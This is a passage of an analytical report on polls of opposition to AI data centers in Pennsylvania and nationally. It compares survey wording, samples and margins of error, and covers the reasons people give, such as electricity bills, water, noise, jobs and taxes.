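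Young people's opposition to data centers does not seem to come from unusual pessimism about AI's effect on the economy. *Skynet in Scranton* (Trende, 2025), an analysis of the Emerson poll, reports that 32% of Pennsylvanians aged 18 to 29 expected AI to help the economy, compared with 17% of the middle-aged.

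## How the result compares with other polls

Polls from November 2025 to October 2026 found that anywhere from 35% to 79% of Pennsylvanians opposed data centers. Changes in opinion explain only part of that range, because the pollsters also asked about different places, interviewed different groups and reached people in different ways.

Comparing polls that differ in one respect and match in most others can help separate these influences. Quinnipiac asked the local question in the same words in February and July, so a difference between the two results should mostly reflect change over time. Two other pollsters interviewed Pennsylvania voters in the same week of August, one about data centers in their community and the other about data centers in the United States. Emerson's November 2025 poll is the hardest to compare because it differs from Quinnipiac's in date, wording, population and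 method.

| Dates | Poll | Sample | Question | Oppose | Support | Neutral or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–23 Nov. 2025 | Emerson College Polling | 2,000 adults | Data centers being built in Pennsylvania | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 19–23 Nov. 2025 | Emerson College Polling | 2,000 adults | Data centers being built in or near their community | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| 19–23 Feb. 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 836 registered voters | "Would you support or oppose building an AI data center in your community?" | 68% | 20% | 12% |
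| 9–13 July 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 895 registered voters | Same words as in February | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| 17–21 Aug. 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer, New York Times and Siena | 760 likely voters | Building AI data centers in the United States | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| 17–23 Aug. 2026 | Yost, Franklin & Marshall | 501 registered voters | Having a data center built in their community | 79% | not given | not given |
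| Week of 18 Aug. 2026 | Alvino Young, Ohio River Valley Institute | Adults | Data center construction in Pennsylvania | 65% | not given | not given |
| 1–5 Oct. 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,159 likely voters | Whether AI data centers in Pennsylvania will do more harm or more good | 64% (more harm) | 24% (more good) | 12% |

The table quotes Quinnipiac's local question in full, while the other entries follow the pollsters' summaries of their questions. It omits a survey of 600 likely Pennsylvania voters that the polling firm Global Strategy Group conducted for an environmental group, because the account of it in NRDC's *Battleground Pennsylvania* is about electricity bills.

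### Whether opposition grew between February and July

Quinnipiac announced the increase in the headline of its July release. Opposition to a local data center had gone from 68% to 74%. With effective sample sizes of about 435 in February and 520 in July:

margin on the change = 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 435 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 520) = 0.058, or 5.8 points

The 6-point rise barely exceeds that margin. The true rise was probably between almost nothing and 12 points. If opinion had not changed, two samples of this size would differ by 6 points or more about 4% of the time.

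Because Quinnipiac rounds to whole percentages, the reported rise from 68% to 74% could be 5.1 points, which is within the margin of error, or 6.9 points, which is clearly outside it. The fall in support from 20% to 16% is within its margin of 4.9 points, so chance could account for it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll may also have started weighting by party and past vote between the two surveys, but this probably did not cause the rise. Adjusting February's party groups to their July sizes lowers the February figure to 67% and makes the rise about 7 points. The published figures are not enough to calculate how any weighting by past vote changed the mix of people within each party.

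The two polls also differed in what came before the local question. None of February's published questions mentioned AI. In July, interviewers read out a list of election issues that included AI data centers. Immediately before the local question, they asked people for their opinion of AI and how closely they were following news about AI data centers. Since 47% had an unfavorable opinion of AI and 22% a favorable one, many people had just expressed a dislike of AI when they answered the local question. That could have added to the opposition.

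Quinnipiac's two polls alone are therefore fairly weak evidence of a rise. A national survey from almost the same months provides much stronger evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, whether they would oppose or support new data centers in their area, with "neither" as a third option. Opposition rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 6.9 to 16.6 points.

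Most respondents took part in both waves. For these 1,241 people, the researchers could compare each person's summer answer with their spring answer, so the change could not come from drawing a different set of people. By this measure, opposition rose 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The interval is about a quarter narrower than the one from comparing the two full samples. Getting the same precision from separate samples would have taken nearly twice as many interviews.

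When a survey interviews the same people twice, the first interview may make them pay more attention to the subject. If that had turned them against data centers, it might also have affected their views of AI, but the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States only fell from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes the rise in opposition to local data centers as the largest shift on any AI question in these surveys.

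Annenberg also measured how strongly people felt, which Quinnipiac did not. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%, while mild opposition fell from 18% to 16%. Some people who had been mildly opposed, undecided or supportive probably became strongly opposed. Quinnipiac's poll would not have detected a shift from mild to strong opposition, so the 6-point rise in Pennsylvania could understate how much opposition intensified.

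Annenberg found a rise about twice as large as Quinnipiac's, but the difference between the two rises has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points. Opinion in Pennsylvania may therefore have shifted as much as opinion nationwide.

The February poll came in the middle of a steep national rise in opposition to local data centers. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) gives results from the firm's online surveys of registered voters. The share who opposed a data center in their local area was 26% in March 2025, 52% in December 2025 and 65% in April 2026. Support fell from 51% to 36% and then to about 25%. The firm gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for the December survey of 1,520 people and 2 points for the April survey of 2,702. These margins are modeled and depend on assumptions about how the online samples represent voters, but the change in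 opinion is too large for this to matter much.

Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports a similar trend. National opposition to data centers in or near people's communities rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, though the July figure is for likely voters only.

Annenberg, Change Research and Emerson recruited respondents and worded their questions differently, so the same error is unlikely to have produced a false rise in all three series. Together with Quinnipiac's own repeat, they make it very likely that opposition in Pennsylvania grew after February, though by how much is uncertain. The 68% figure probably understates voters' opposition in the second half of 2026.

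### How much the place in the question matters

In August, Franklin & Marshall College found that 79% of registered voters opposed a data center in their community. In the same week, a poll for The Philadelphia Inquirer, the New York Times and Siena University found that 62% of likely voters opposed building AI data centers in the United States. The 17-point gap is too wide to be due to chance, since its margin of error is at most about 7 points even if weighting halved the Inquirer poll's effective sample size. The polls were also too close together for opinion to have changed between them.

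The two polls differed in whom they surveyed as well as the place they asked about. Franklin & Marshall drew its sample from a list of registered voters, sent those selected a letter about the survey, and let them answer by phone or online. Yost gives a margin of error of 5.5 points, which includes the effect of weighting. The Inquirer poll was limited to likely voters. This difference in population could explain the entire gap only if likely voters were no more than 55% of registered voters and every other registered voter was opposed, which is hard to believe.

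The mention of AI does not explain the gap either. The Inquirer poll's question was about data centers for artificial intelligence, while Franklin & Marshall's summary refers only to a data center. If people dislike AI, mentioning it should have raised opposition in the Inquirer poll and brought the two results closer.

Franklin & Marshall's 79% is five points above Quinnipiac's July result, but the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. The two polls are therefore consistent and don't establish that opposition kept growing between July and August.

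Polls that ask the same people about data centers in their own community and in a wider area give a cleaner estimate of how the location affects answers, because the sample, date and method are the same. Emerson's Pennsylvania poll found that opposition was 7 points higher for data centers near people's communities than for those in the state. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) found a 10-point difference among registered voters nationwide. In that poll, 43% supported and 34% opposed building data centers in the United States, while 35% supported and 44% opposed building them in their own community. The memo is from June, but the 1,003 interviews took place from 9 to 19 April.

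In Change Research's April poll, about 53% of respondents opposed data center construction in the country, 65% opposed it in their local area, and 73% or 74% opposed it on property near their home. Quinnipiac asked about "your community" without defining it, so some people may have pictured a site down the road and others a site across the county, which would have affected their answers. Judging by Change Research's figures, a question about property near the home might have raised the 68% opposition in Pennsylvania by several points.

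Asking about the respondent's own area rather than the state or the country added 7 to 12 points of opposition in these three polls. The same effect in Pennsylvania in August would account for roughly 40% to 70% of the gap between the Franklin & Marshall and Inquirer polls. The rest could come from differences in the populations surveyed, the pollsters' methods and chance.

Change Research's earlier surveys also found more opposition to local data centers than to data centers in general. In March 2025, when most voters still supported data centers nationally, opposition was 12 points higher on the local question than on the national one. The gap was 10 points in December and 12 again in April 2026. It stayed about the same while national opposition rose from 14% to 53%, so "not in my backyard" does not explain the rise well, though it describes part of the opposition at any given time.

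The Ohio River Valley Institute survey that Alvino Young describes found that 65% of respondents opposed building data centers in Pennsylvania, almost evenly divided between those strongly and somewhat opposed. Respondents were first asked what they associated with data centers, and their answers were mostly negative. Recalling electricity bills or a local dispute just before the question may have pushed some toward opposition. The result is still close to the Inquirer poll's 62%, though the institute surveyed adults and asked about the state instead of the country.

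### Whether the words "AI" and "clean energy" change the answer

Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center," so some of the opposition could have been a reaction to AI. Change Research tested this in April with two versions of its question. One described data centers as powering technologies such as artificial intelligence, and the other as facilities that store information and process data.

On the national question, 55% were opposed in the version that mentioned AI and 51% in the version that didn't. If half the sample heard each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so the effect could be anywhere from zero to 8 points. The Change Research report describes the differences as minimal on the questions about people's local area and property near their home.

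Mentioning AI therefore probably contributed little to the 68% in Pennsylvania. However, the test was national and online, and it came after a year of news coverage linking data centers with AI, so many people given the version without AI may have thought of it anyway. The test measures only the effect of the term and cannot show how people would feel about data centers that had nothing to do with AI.

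Describing the power supply made far more difference. In the Global Strategy Group poll, opposition to a local data center exceeded support by 9 points. When the question described one powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels, support exceeded opposition by 31 points, a swing of 40 points. Support led by 39 points when the power came from new wind and solar in place of fossil fuels, but opposition led by 21 points when it came from new coal plants and by 18 points when it came from new diesel or gas generators beside the data center.

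The client, Climate Power, advocates for clean energy, and the memo recommends campaign messages that support that goal. A question that contrasts clean energy with fossil fuels also encourages people to choose the more attractive option. Real developers usually offer a more complicated package, and residents may not believe their promises. The size of the swing still suggests that many people who oppose a data center described in a few words would consider one on different terms. But Pennsylvania attracts developers partly because of its natural gas, so the unpopular gas generators are closer to what many communities there are likely to be offered.

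### Why Emerson found much less opposition

Three months before Quinnipiac's February poll, an Emerson poll found that 42% of Pennsylvanians opposed data centers in or near their community and 34% supported them. In Quinnipiac's poll, opposition was 26 points higher, support was 14 points lower, and the share who took no side was 12 points lower.

Emerson offered a neutral option, and 24% of its respondents were neutral or had no opinion. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked only whether people would support or oppose a data center, and recorded no opinion when someone declined to choose. If Emerson had done the same and this group had shrunk to Quinnipiac's 12%, opposition would have reached only 54%, even if everyone who left the group had chosen "oppose."

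The neutral option also cannot explain why support was 14 points higher in Emerson's poll. Such an option can draw people away from "support," but it gives nobody a reason to choose "support." Among those who took a side, 55% were opposed in Emerson's poll and 77% in Quinnipiac's.

Some of the difference between Emerson's Pennsylvania poll and Quinnipiac's is probably due to when they were taken. National opposition rose 21 points in Emerson's polls between December and July, or nearly 3 points a month, and 13 points in Change Research's polls in the four months from December to April. At those rates, opposition would have grown by 8 to 10 points between the two Pennsylvania polls. The national trend is a reasonable guide to Pennsylvania because Emerson's national results in December (42% opposed, 33% in support) were almost identical to its Pennsylvania results in November.

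Support fell more slowly than opposition rose. On the same assumptions, it would have dropped by 2 to 8 points over those three months. The date and the neutral option together therefore leave at least 6 of the 14 points unexplained.

Interviewing adults instead of registered voters probably made only a small difference. If four-fifths of adults are registered and 68% of those registered were opposed, opposition among all adults would still have been 54% even if no unregistered adults were opposed. Emerson also used an online panel of voters and matched their responses to the voter file, so many of its 2,000 adults must have been registered.

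The effect of the different survey methods is harder to assess. Emerson College Polling texted people a link to a web survey and added respondents from a panel, while Quinnipiac's interviewers called random phone numbers. People who join panels or respond to a text may have different views from people who agree to a phone interview. People may also find it easier to choose "neutral" on a screen than to tell an interviewer they have no view.

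Online polls can differ greatly from each other, so comparing them with telephone polls would not settle the question. Change Research and the Global Strategy Group both surveyed registered voters online in April, less than two weeks apart. Change Research found 65% opposed to data centers in their local area, while the Global Strategy Group found 44% opposed to them in their community. This 21-point gap is almost as large as the one between Quinnipiac and Emerson. The two firms were also 19 points apart on the national question. How a pollster recruits respondents, which answers it offers and what it asks beforehand can evidently shift reported opposition more than the choice between a local and a general question does.

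The polls give a rough estimate of the date's effect on the Emerson result, a maximum for the effect of the neutral option, and good reason to think that the difference between adults and registered voters was minor. They can't separate the effect of texting and panels from that of other features of Emerson's survey, such as question order.

The effect of a neutral option also depends on when a poll was taken. A neutral answer appeals most to people who know little about a subject, and in November 2025, 43% of Emerson College Polling's respondents were not too familiar or not at all familiar with data centers. By July, only 10% of Emerson's national sample was neutral, down from about a quarter in December. Emerson's gap with Quinnipiac had also narrowed, to 11 points, though this compares Emerson's national result with Quinnipiac's Pennsylvania one. But a quarter of Annenberg's respondents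 still chose "neither" that summer, so knowing more about data centers did not lead everyone to take a side.

A pollster could measure the effect of the neutral option by offering it to a random half of the sample, as Change Research did with the mention of AI. Until someone does that in Pennsylvania, the direction of the change between November and February is more reliable than its size. The Emerson poll makes it doubtful that a large majority would have opposed a local data center in 2025, whichever pollster had asked.

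### The October question about harm and good

In October, Quinnipiac asked likely voters whether AI data centers in Pennsylvania would do more good or more harm, instead of repeating the local question. In that poll, 64% expected more harm and 24% expected more good, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points.

The 64% and July's 74% come from different questions, so the difference between them can't be read as a 10-point fall. July's question was about what people expected to happen in the whole state, not what they would support. Someone could expect data centers to benefit Pennsylvania and still oppose one nearby, or expect them to do harm overall and still accept one in a community that needs the tax revenue.

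The October survey also polled a different population. It was the Quinnipiac University Poll's first survey of likely voters in Pennsylvania in the 2026 election cycle, so Quinnipiac warns that the results cannot be compared with its earlier surveys of registered voters.

The different question is a better explanation for the lower figure than the change of population, which probably did not lower it. The October sample was more favorable to Democrats, who led by 15 points on which party should control the US House, compared with 6 points among registered voters in July. Some of that difference could be a real shift during the campaign. But Democrats are more critical of data centers than Republicans, so a more Democratic sample should have raised the share expecting harm.

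October's result is much closer to those of the other general questions. Polls since August found that 62% of likely voters opposed building data centers in the country, 65% of adults opposed building them in Pennsylvania, and 64% of likely voters expected them to do the state more harm than good. The two local polls since July found 74% and 79% opposed. The wording and populations vary too much for a meaningful average, but all of these polls found a clear majority critical of data centers.

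The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Pennsylvanians want action in Harrisburg on data centers, pollster says* (2026) reports that on 24 November a pollster previewed a forthcoming poll for The Center Square, a news service. In that poll, Pennsylvanians wanted state lawmakers to act on data centers. People who want lawmakers to act may not oppose a local data center, since they might accept one under strict rules and want the legislature to write those rules.

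## Why people oppose a data center near them

Quinnipiac did not ask the 68% who opposed a local data center in February for their reasons, but it did ask opponents in a national poll a month later. That poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), surveyed 1,397 US adults, who opposed an AI data center in their community by 65% to 24%. Interviewers read opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Supporters heard a different list, from which 77% chose job creation, 53% tax revenue and 47% the potential for a tech hub.

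Nationally, 56% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats opposed a data center near them, a party split similar to Pennsylvania's. Pennsylvanians' reasons for opposing one are therefore probably similar to those given nationally.

### How the list shaped the answers

Opponents could choose any number of the three reasons, and those who chose at least one picked two on average. At least 47% of opponents must have chosen both electricity costs and water use, because the shares choosing each add up to 136% and 11% chose none of the three.

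Quinnipiac read opponents three possible reasons, and 72% accepted electricity costs as a reason for their opposition. People easily agree with a reason they have just heard, and a list also reminds them of concerns they might not have raised themselves. Someone who objected mainly to losing farmland, or to AI, could only choose from the three reasons or accept none. The 72% could therefore be much larger than the share who would drop their opposition if data centers didn't raise their bills.

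Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a local AI data center in March. In a separate web survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth were concerned about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the rest had concerns about AI.

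Supporters also gave fewer reasons when they weren't given a list to choose from. Jobs came up in 55% of their answers, but tax revenue came up in only 13%, a quarter of the share who chose it from Quinnipiac's list.

Open questions can understate how many people share a concern, because people tend to give the one or two reasons that come to mind first. The 82% of opponents who didn't mention water may include many who worry about it. Other pollsters offered a list but limited how many concerns people could choose. Global Strategy Group asked voters for their top three, and Caltech asked for a single major one.

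| Poll, 2026 | How people gave their reasons | Electricity | Water | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Opponents chose any of three listed reasons | 72% (costs) | 64% | 41% |
| Global Strategy Group, April | Voters ranked their top three concerns | 38% (costs) | 27% | not given |
| Gallup, April | Opponents answered in their own words | 18% (energy use) | 18% | part of the 16% for pollution |
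| Caltech, May | Respondents named one major concern | not given | 27% | 5% |

The polls questioned different groups, but that can hardly explain why the share of people citing noise ranges from 41% to 5%. Many people seem to accept noise as one more reason to oppose a data center, but few give it as their main reason.

Electricity costs tend to be the top concern in surveys that list them. In a survey for the advocacy group Climate Power, voters saw two concerns at a time and chose the more worrying one. They chose utility costs in 64% of those matchups, more often than any other concern, according to the group's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 58.8% of adults would think about higher energy or water prices and 50.4% about harm to the environment.

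When opponents explain their views without a list of reasons to choose from, they mention the environment most. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked 3,200 adults to do this for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and the opponents' most common words were "water," "resources" and "environment." People may think of water on their own and agree about utility bills once someone mentions the subject.

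### Quality of life and electricity prices

People may not know why they support or oppose a data center. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, looked at which expectations went together with support or opposition instead of asking people for their reasons. In November 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they thought a large facility nearby would affect their community's quality of life, economy, long-term employment, pollution and electricity prices. It also asked how they would feel about having a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory or a large warehouse near them.

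Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that 66% of people expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs. People who thought prices would fall were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who thought prices would rise. The link between price expectations and support weakened by about half when Ansolabehere controlled for the other four expectations. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices.

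People who expect a worse quality of life tend to oppose data centers, but this kind of correlation can't show that the expectation came first. Someone who already dislikes data centers, for whatever reason, will probably also say that one would make the community a worse place to live.

"Quality of life" is also broad enough to include the other worries. If people expect life to get worse because their bills will go up, holding quality of life constant removes part of the effect of bills. Only 8% of the sample, or about 80 respondents, expected prices to fall, so the comparison on prices rests on few people. A belief that most people share also does little to explain why they disagree about data centers, although it could still lower support among all of them.

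In Gallup's survey, 73% of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy were opposed, compared with 65% of those who did not. The gap was much wider for worry about the quality of the environment, with 78% opposed among the worried and 52% among everyone else. Together with the Quinnipiac poll, these results make it doubtful that electricity bills are the main difference between opponents and supporters.

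The Harvard survey is also dated, because opinion has changed quickly. In November 2025, about 40% supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one, which means many of the people who opposed one in 2026 had not yet formed that view.

### Electricity bills

Pennsylvanians who expect data centers to raise their electricity bills have good evidence. The state belongs to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available in a later year, whether or not they run. It forecasts the highest demand for that year, adds a reserve, and accepts offers starting with the cheapest. All the plants receive the same price, so extra demand from data centers makes capacity more expensive for everyone. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

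PJM (2026) bought 138,318 megawatts in July 2026 at $325 per megawatt per day:

138,318 × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

That auction covers the year beginning June 2028. The price had risen from $28.92 for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). This ninefold increase had been in effect for more than eight months when Quinnipiac called Pennsylvania voters in February.

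PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38%, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, or 46%, Utility Dive reports. RTO Insider reports that the monitor has estimated such effects by running alternative auction scenarios.

In the December 2025 capacity auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs attributed to data centers was for data centers that weren't built yet, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

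The effect on a household is smaller than these totals suggest, because capacity is only part of the wholesale cost of power, which is itself only part of a bill. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 a year for each of PJM's 67 million residents, but businesses and data centers pay much of that. PJM expected the auction for the year starting in June 2026 to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, Energy Central reports. Other power costs also rose. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% in a year, according to Utility Dive.

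The best evidence for the industry's side is *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study led by the Electric Power Research Institute. It estimates that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. This can happen because much of a power system's cost is fixed, and a large new customer helps pay for it.

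Developers may choose states where power is getting cheaper, so Watten and colleagues accounted for this by using the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Planned highway length helps predict where data centers went, but it should not otherwise affect electricity prices after controlling for population and the size of the economy.

Their data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. They also warn that limits on supply could reverse the result, and PJM has now reached such a limit. In July it secured 6,831 megawatts less capacity than its reliability requirement. Data centers may well have lowered Pennsylvanians' bills in the past but be raising them now.

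The technology companies reply that they will cover their own costs. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged to do so at the White House in March 2026. The trade group NetChoice cites a campus where Amazon has agreed to pay full price for its electric service and grid connection.

Such an agreement keeps the cost of new power lines off other customers' bills, but not the rise in the market price. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled Texas in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* and found that 371 announced projects added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs. Wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges caused the rest. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Pennsylvania has a different power market, so these amounts don't apply there, but the distinction between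 wholesale prices and transmission charges does. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep their pledge under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers either to contract for their own power plants or to buy capacity in a separate auction.

### Water and noise

A data center's strain on the local water supply depends mostly on whether it uses evaporative cooling. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) cites a Microsoft site in Iowa that used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 while training an AI model. That is about 370,000 gallons a day, not far above the 300,000 that The Institute, a research group in northeastern Pennsylvania, considers typical.

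Data centers use little water nationally compared with how much people worry about it. Fortune (2026) reports that US data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. That is only about 50 gallons a year for each American. The problem is local, because a small water system may have trouble supplying one large campus even if that campus adds little to national use.

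According to Clark and Halsey, operators concede the concern about electricity but call the one about water overblown. Supporters also point to newer cooling systems that reuse one fill of water for up to ten years. But that water still has to be cooled. Evaporative towers consume additional water to do this, while air-cooled equipment uses more electricity, so a system that eases residents' concern about water may add to their concern about bills.

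Noise is the least well measured of the reasons for opposition. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, found no peer-reviewed sound measurements at any named hyperscale site in the United States. The readings they collected, many from residents' own meters or news reports, range from 39 to more than 70 decibels. Some come from beside the equipment and others from people's homes, so the range doesn't show what a typical neighbor hears. None of the six sites they compared is in Pennsylvania.

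Noise complaints are mostly about a constant, low-pitched hum. Low-pitched sound travels farther than higher-pitched sound and passes through walls more easily. Ordinary decibel readings give it less weight, to match human hearing at moderate volumes, so a site can meet a legal limit and still disturb its neighbors. At a site in Loudoun County, Virginia, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 decibels at a property line where the limit was 55, but residents still reported a hum and vibration.

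Operators can reduce the noise. After residents of Prince William County, Virginia, complained, Amazon refitted the fans at its data centers there. Readings fell by about 10 decibels, which most people would hear as roughly half as loud, but some hum remained. The community estimated that the refit cost about $30 million. Liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips directly, should also make data centers quieter because it needs less moving air, but Bray and Dominici found no measurements comparing whole sites. They put data centers with their own gas turbines in a separate category because these make a continuous low rumble more like a power plant's. This category is relevant to Pennsylvania, where natural gas is one of the main attractions for developers.

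### Jobs and tax revenue

Supporters' main reason is jobs, but that argument is stronger for the construction period than for the years after it. Amazon promised an average of 625 permanent jobs at each of its first two Pennsylvania campuses, which would make each a large employer in a rural township. But that is a developer's forecast for very large campuses. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that a single ordinary data center would support only 157 jobs a year, including those at other local businesses.

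Tax revenue per project is harder to estimate. Pennsylvania exempts data center equipment from local property tax, and equipment makes up about 73% of the initial cost. A $10 billion campus would therefore add at most about $2.7 billion of taxable land and buildings, before any local tax break.

Even so, the tax revenue could be substantial for a small township or school district. NetChoice cites a county that expects hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax from an Amazon campus over 25 years. A total of $200 million would average $8 million a year. The industry's case is strongest where the tax base is small and the campus needs few public services. It is weaker for residents of the next township, who may have to live with the noise and traffic without receiving any of the revenue.

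### Whether "not in my backyard" fits

Tim Malloy of Quinnipiac summed up the February result as "Not in my backyard," and Gallup used the same phrase for its national poll. If the phrase means that people accept data centers elsewhere, it describes only some opponents, because a majority of likely voters in Pennsylvania also opposed building them in the country as a whole. It can also mean that people dislike any large project near their homes, which pollsters have tested by asking about other kinds of development.

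People oppose data centers in their area more than almost any other facility. Gallup found that 71% opposed a local data center, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

In August 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults about ten kinds of local development for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building data centers. Respondents supported a warehouse by 44% to 23% and a power plant or other electric infrastructure by 35% to 33%, but opposed a data center by 46% to 26%, so a general dislike of construction can't explain their opposition to data centers. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49% would rather leave it empty and 33% would rather put a data center on it, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored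 Form of Development* (2026).

Dislike of AI might explain some of the opposition to local data centers. In the same poll, people supported more data centers in the country for online banking, streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but split 31% to 33% on data centers for training AI. The National Security Institute ran an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they judge a data center.

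A Napolitan News Service (2026) poll that didn't mention AI described a data center as housing computers for high-speed internet, "remote work, education, and telehealth," and 49% of respondents favored one in their community while 40% opposed it. But this wording also listed benefits, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving AI out. When Change Research varied only the description of what data centers do, mentioning AI raised opposition by just four points on its national question.

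Opposition to data centers also appears to go well beyond opposition to AI. In July, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed a local data center, but only 47% had an unfavorable opinion of AI. So at least 27% of voters, more than a third of the opponents, opposed a data center without expressing an unfavorable opinion of AI. Nationally, opposition to local data centers rose sharply between spring and summer, while expectations of AI hardly changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Clark and Halsey found noticeably more support among regular AI users in December 2025, so the link between AI use and support may have weakened as data centers became better known.

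In Quinnipiac University's July poll, Pennsylvanians who were following news about data centers very closely opposed a local one by 86% to 12%, compared with 60% to 15% among those who were not following closely. These results provide no evidence that people who pay attention become more favorable, although the phrase "not in my backyard" often implies that opposition is a reflex that would fade with knowledge.

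People who follow news about data centers closely differ from those who don't mainly in that more of them have made up their minds. The poll doesn't show that news coverage creates opposition. Among people with an opinion, 88% of the closest followers and 80% of the least attentive were opposed, a difference within the margin of error of about 10 points. Some of the people who follow the news may have started because a developer had proposed a data center nearby.

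Global Strategy Group found a similar pattern when it compared counties. Rural voters in places with a disputed project viewed data centers unfavorably by 46% to 34%, while voters nationwide viewed them favorably by 39% to 35%. People in counties with existing data centers had views similar to those of voters nationwide. Opposition seems more closely tied to a local dispute than to having a data center in the county, though developers may also have built first where residents objected least.

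"Not in my backyard" therefore describes only the voters who want data centers built somewhere else. Many others object to AI, and many expect costs, such as higher bills, that don't depend on living next to the building.

### What changes people's minds

Putting a data center's resource use in context had little effect on opposition in one experiment. Clark and Halsey, both at Caltech, had YouGov survey 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Everyone read how much water and electricity a large data center used in a month. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses, and another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or an aluminum smelter. More than 60% opposed a local data center. Such comparisons can make a number seem large as easily as small, so the experiment doesn't rule out that other information would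 change opinions.

The Rainey Center, a policy group that recommends ways to win support for data centers, reported much more encouraging results in *Data Centers: Voters Are Persuadable* (2026). In May 2026, it told 1,010 voters that many modern data centers reuse the same water for years. Afterward, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less supportive, a net shift of 31 points. The net shift was 36 points for a message about lower property taxes and 35 points for one about blue-collar jobs.

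These figures are much weaker evidence than results from a randomized experiment. The Rainey Center had no comparison group that did not receive the message, and it asked people to report their own change of mind. Someone who already supported data centers could answer "more supportive" without changing sides, and people are more likely to give that answer after a flattering statement. The Center's best-scoring argument also included the claim that new data centers "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid," which is untrue of many projects in PJM.

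Offers that change the project itself seem to shift opinion more. Blue Rose Research surveyed 5,428 voters for Climate Power just before Quinnipiac's February poll. They opposed data centers powered by fossil fuels by 16 points but supported those powered by clean energy by 25 points. That 41-point swing is almost the same as the one Global Strategy Group found two months later, but Climate Power sponsored both surveys, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. With clean power, the share of voters who thought a data center would help their utility bills or leave them unchanged also rose, from 35% to 53%.

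Rules for AI also had a large effect in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for them. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would keep out a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would keep out one with safety guardrails. Guardrails on AI would not affect bills, water or noise, so if the 19-point difference is even roughly right, a good part of the opposition is about what the computers are for.

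Money might persuade some people too. The University of Virginia researchers asked everyone who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying the median amount to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, according to the National Security Institute. People may name a high price when nobody is offering to pay. The median amount would also leave half of those asked unconvinced.

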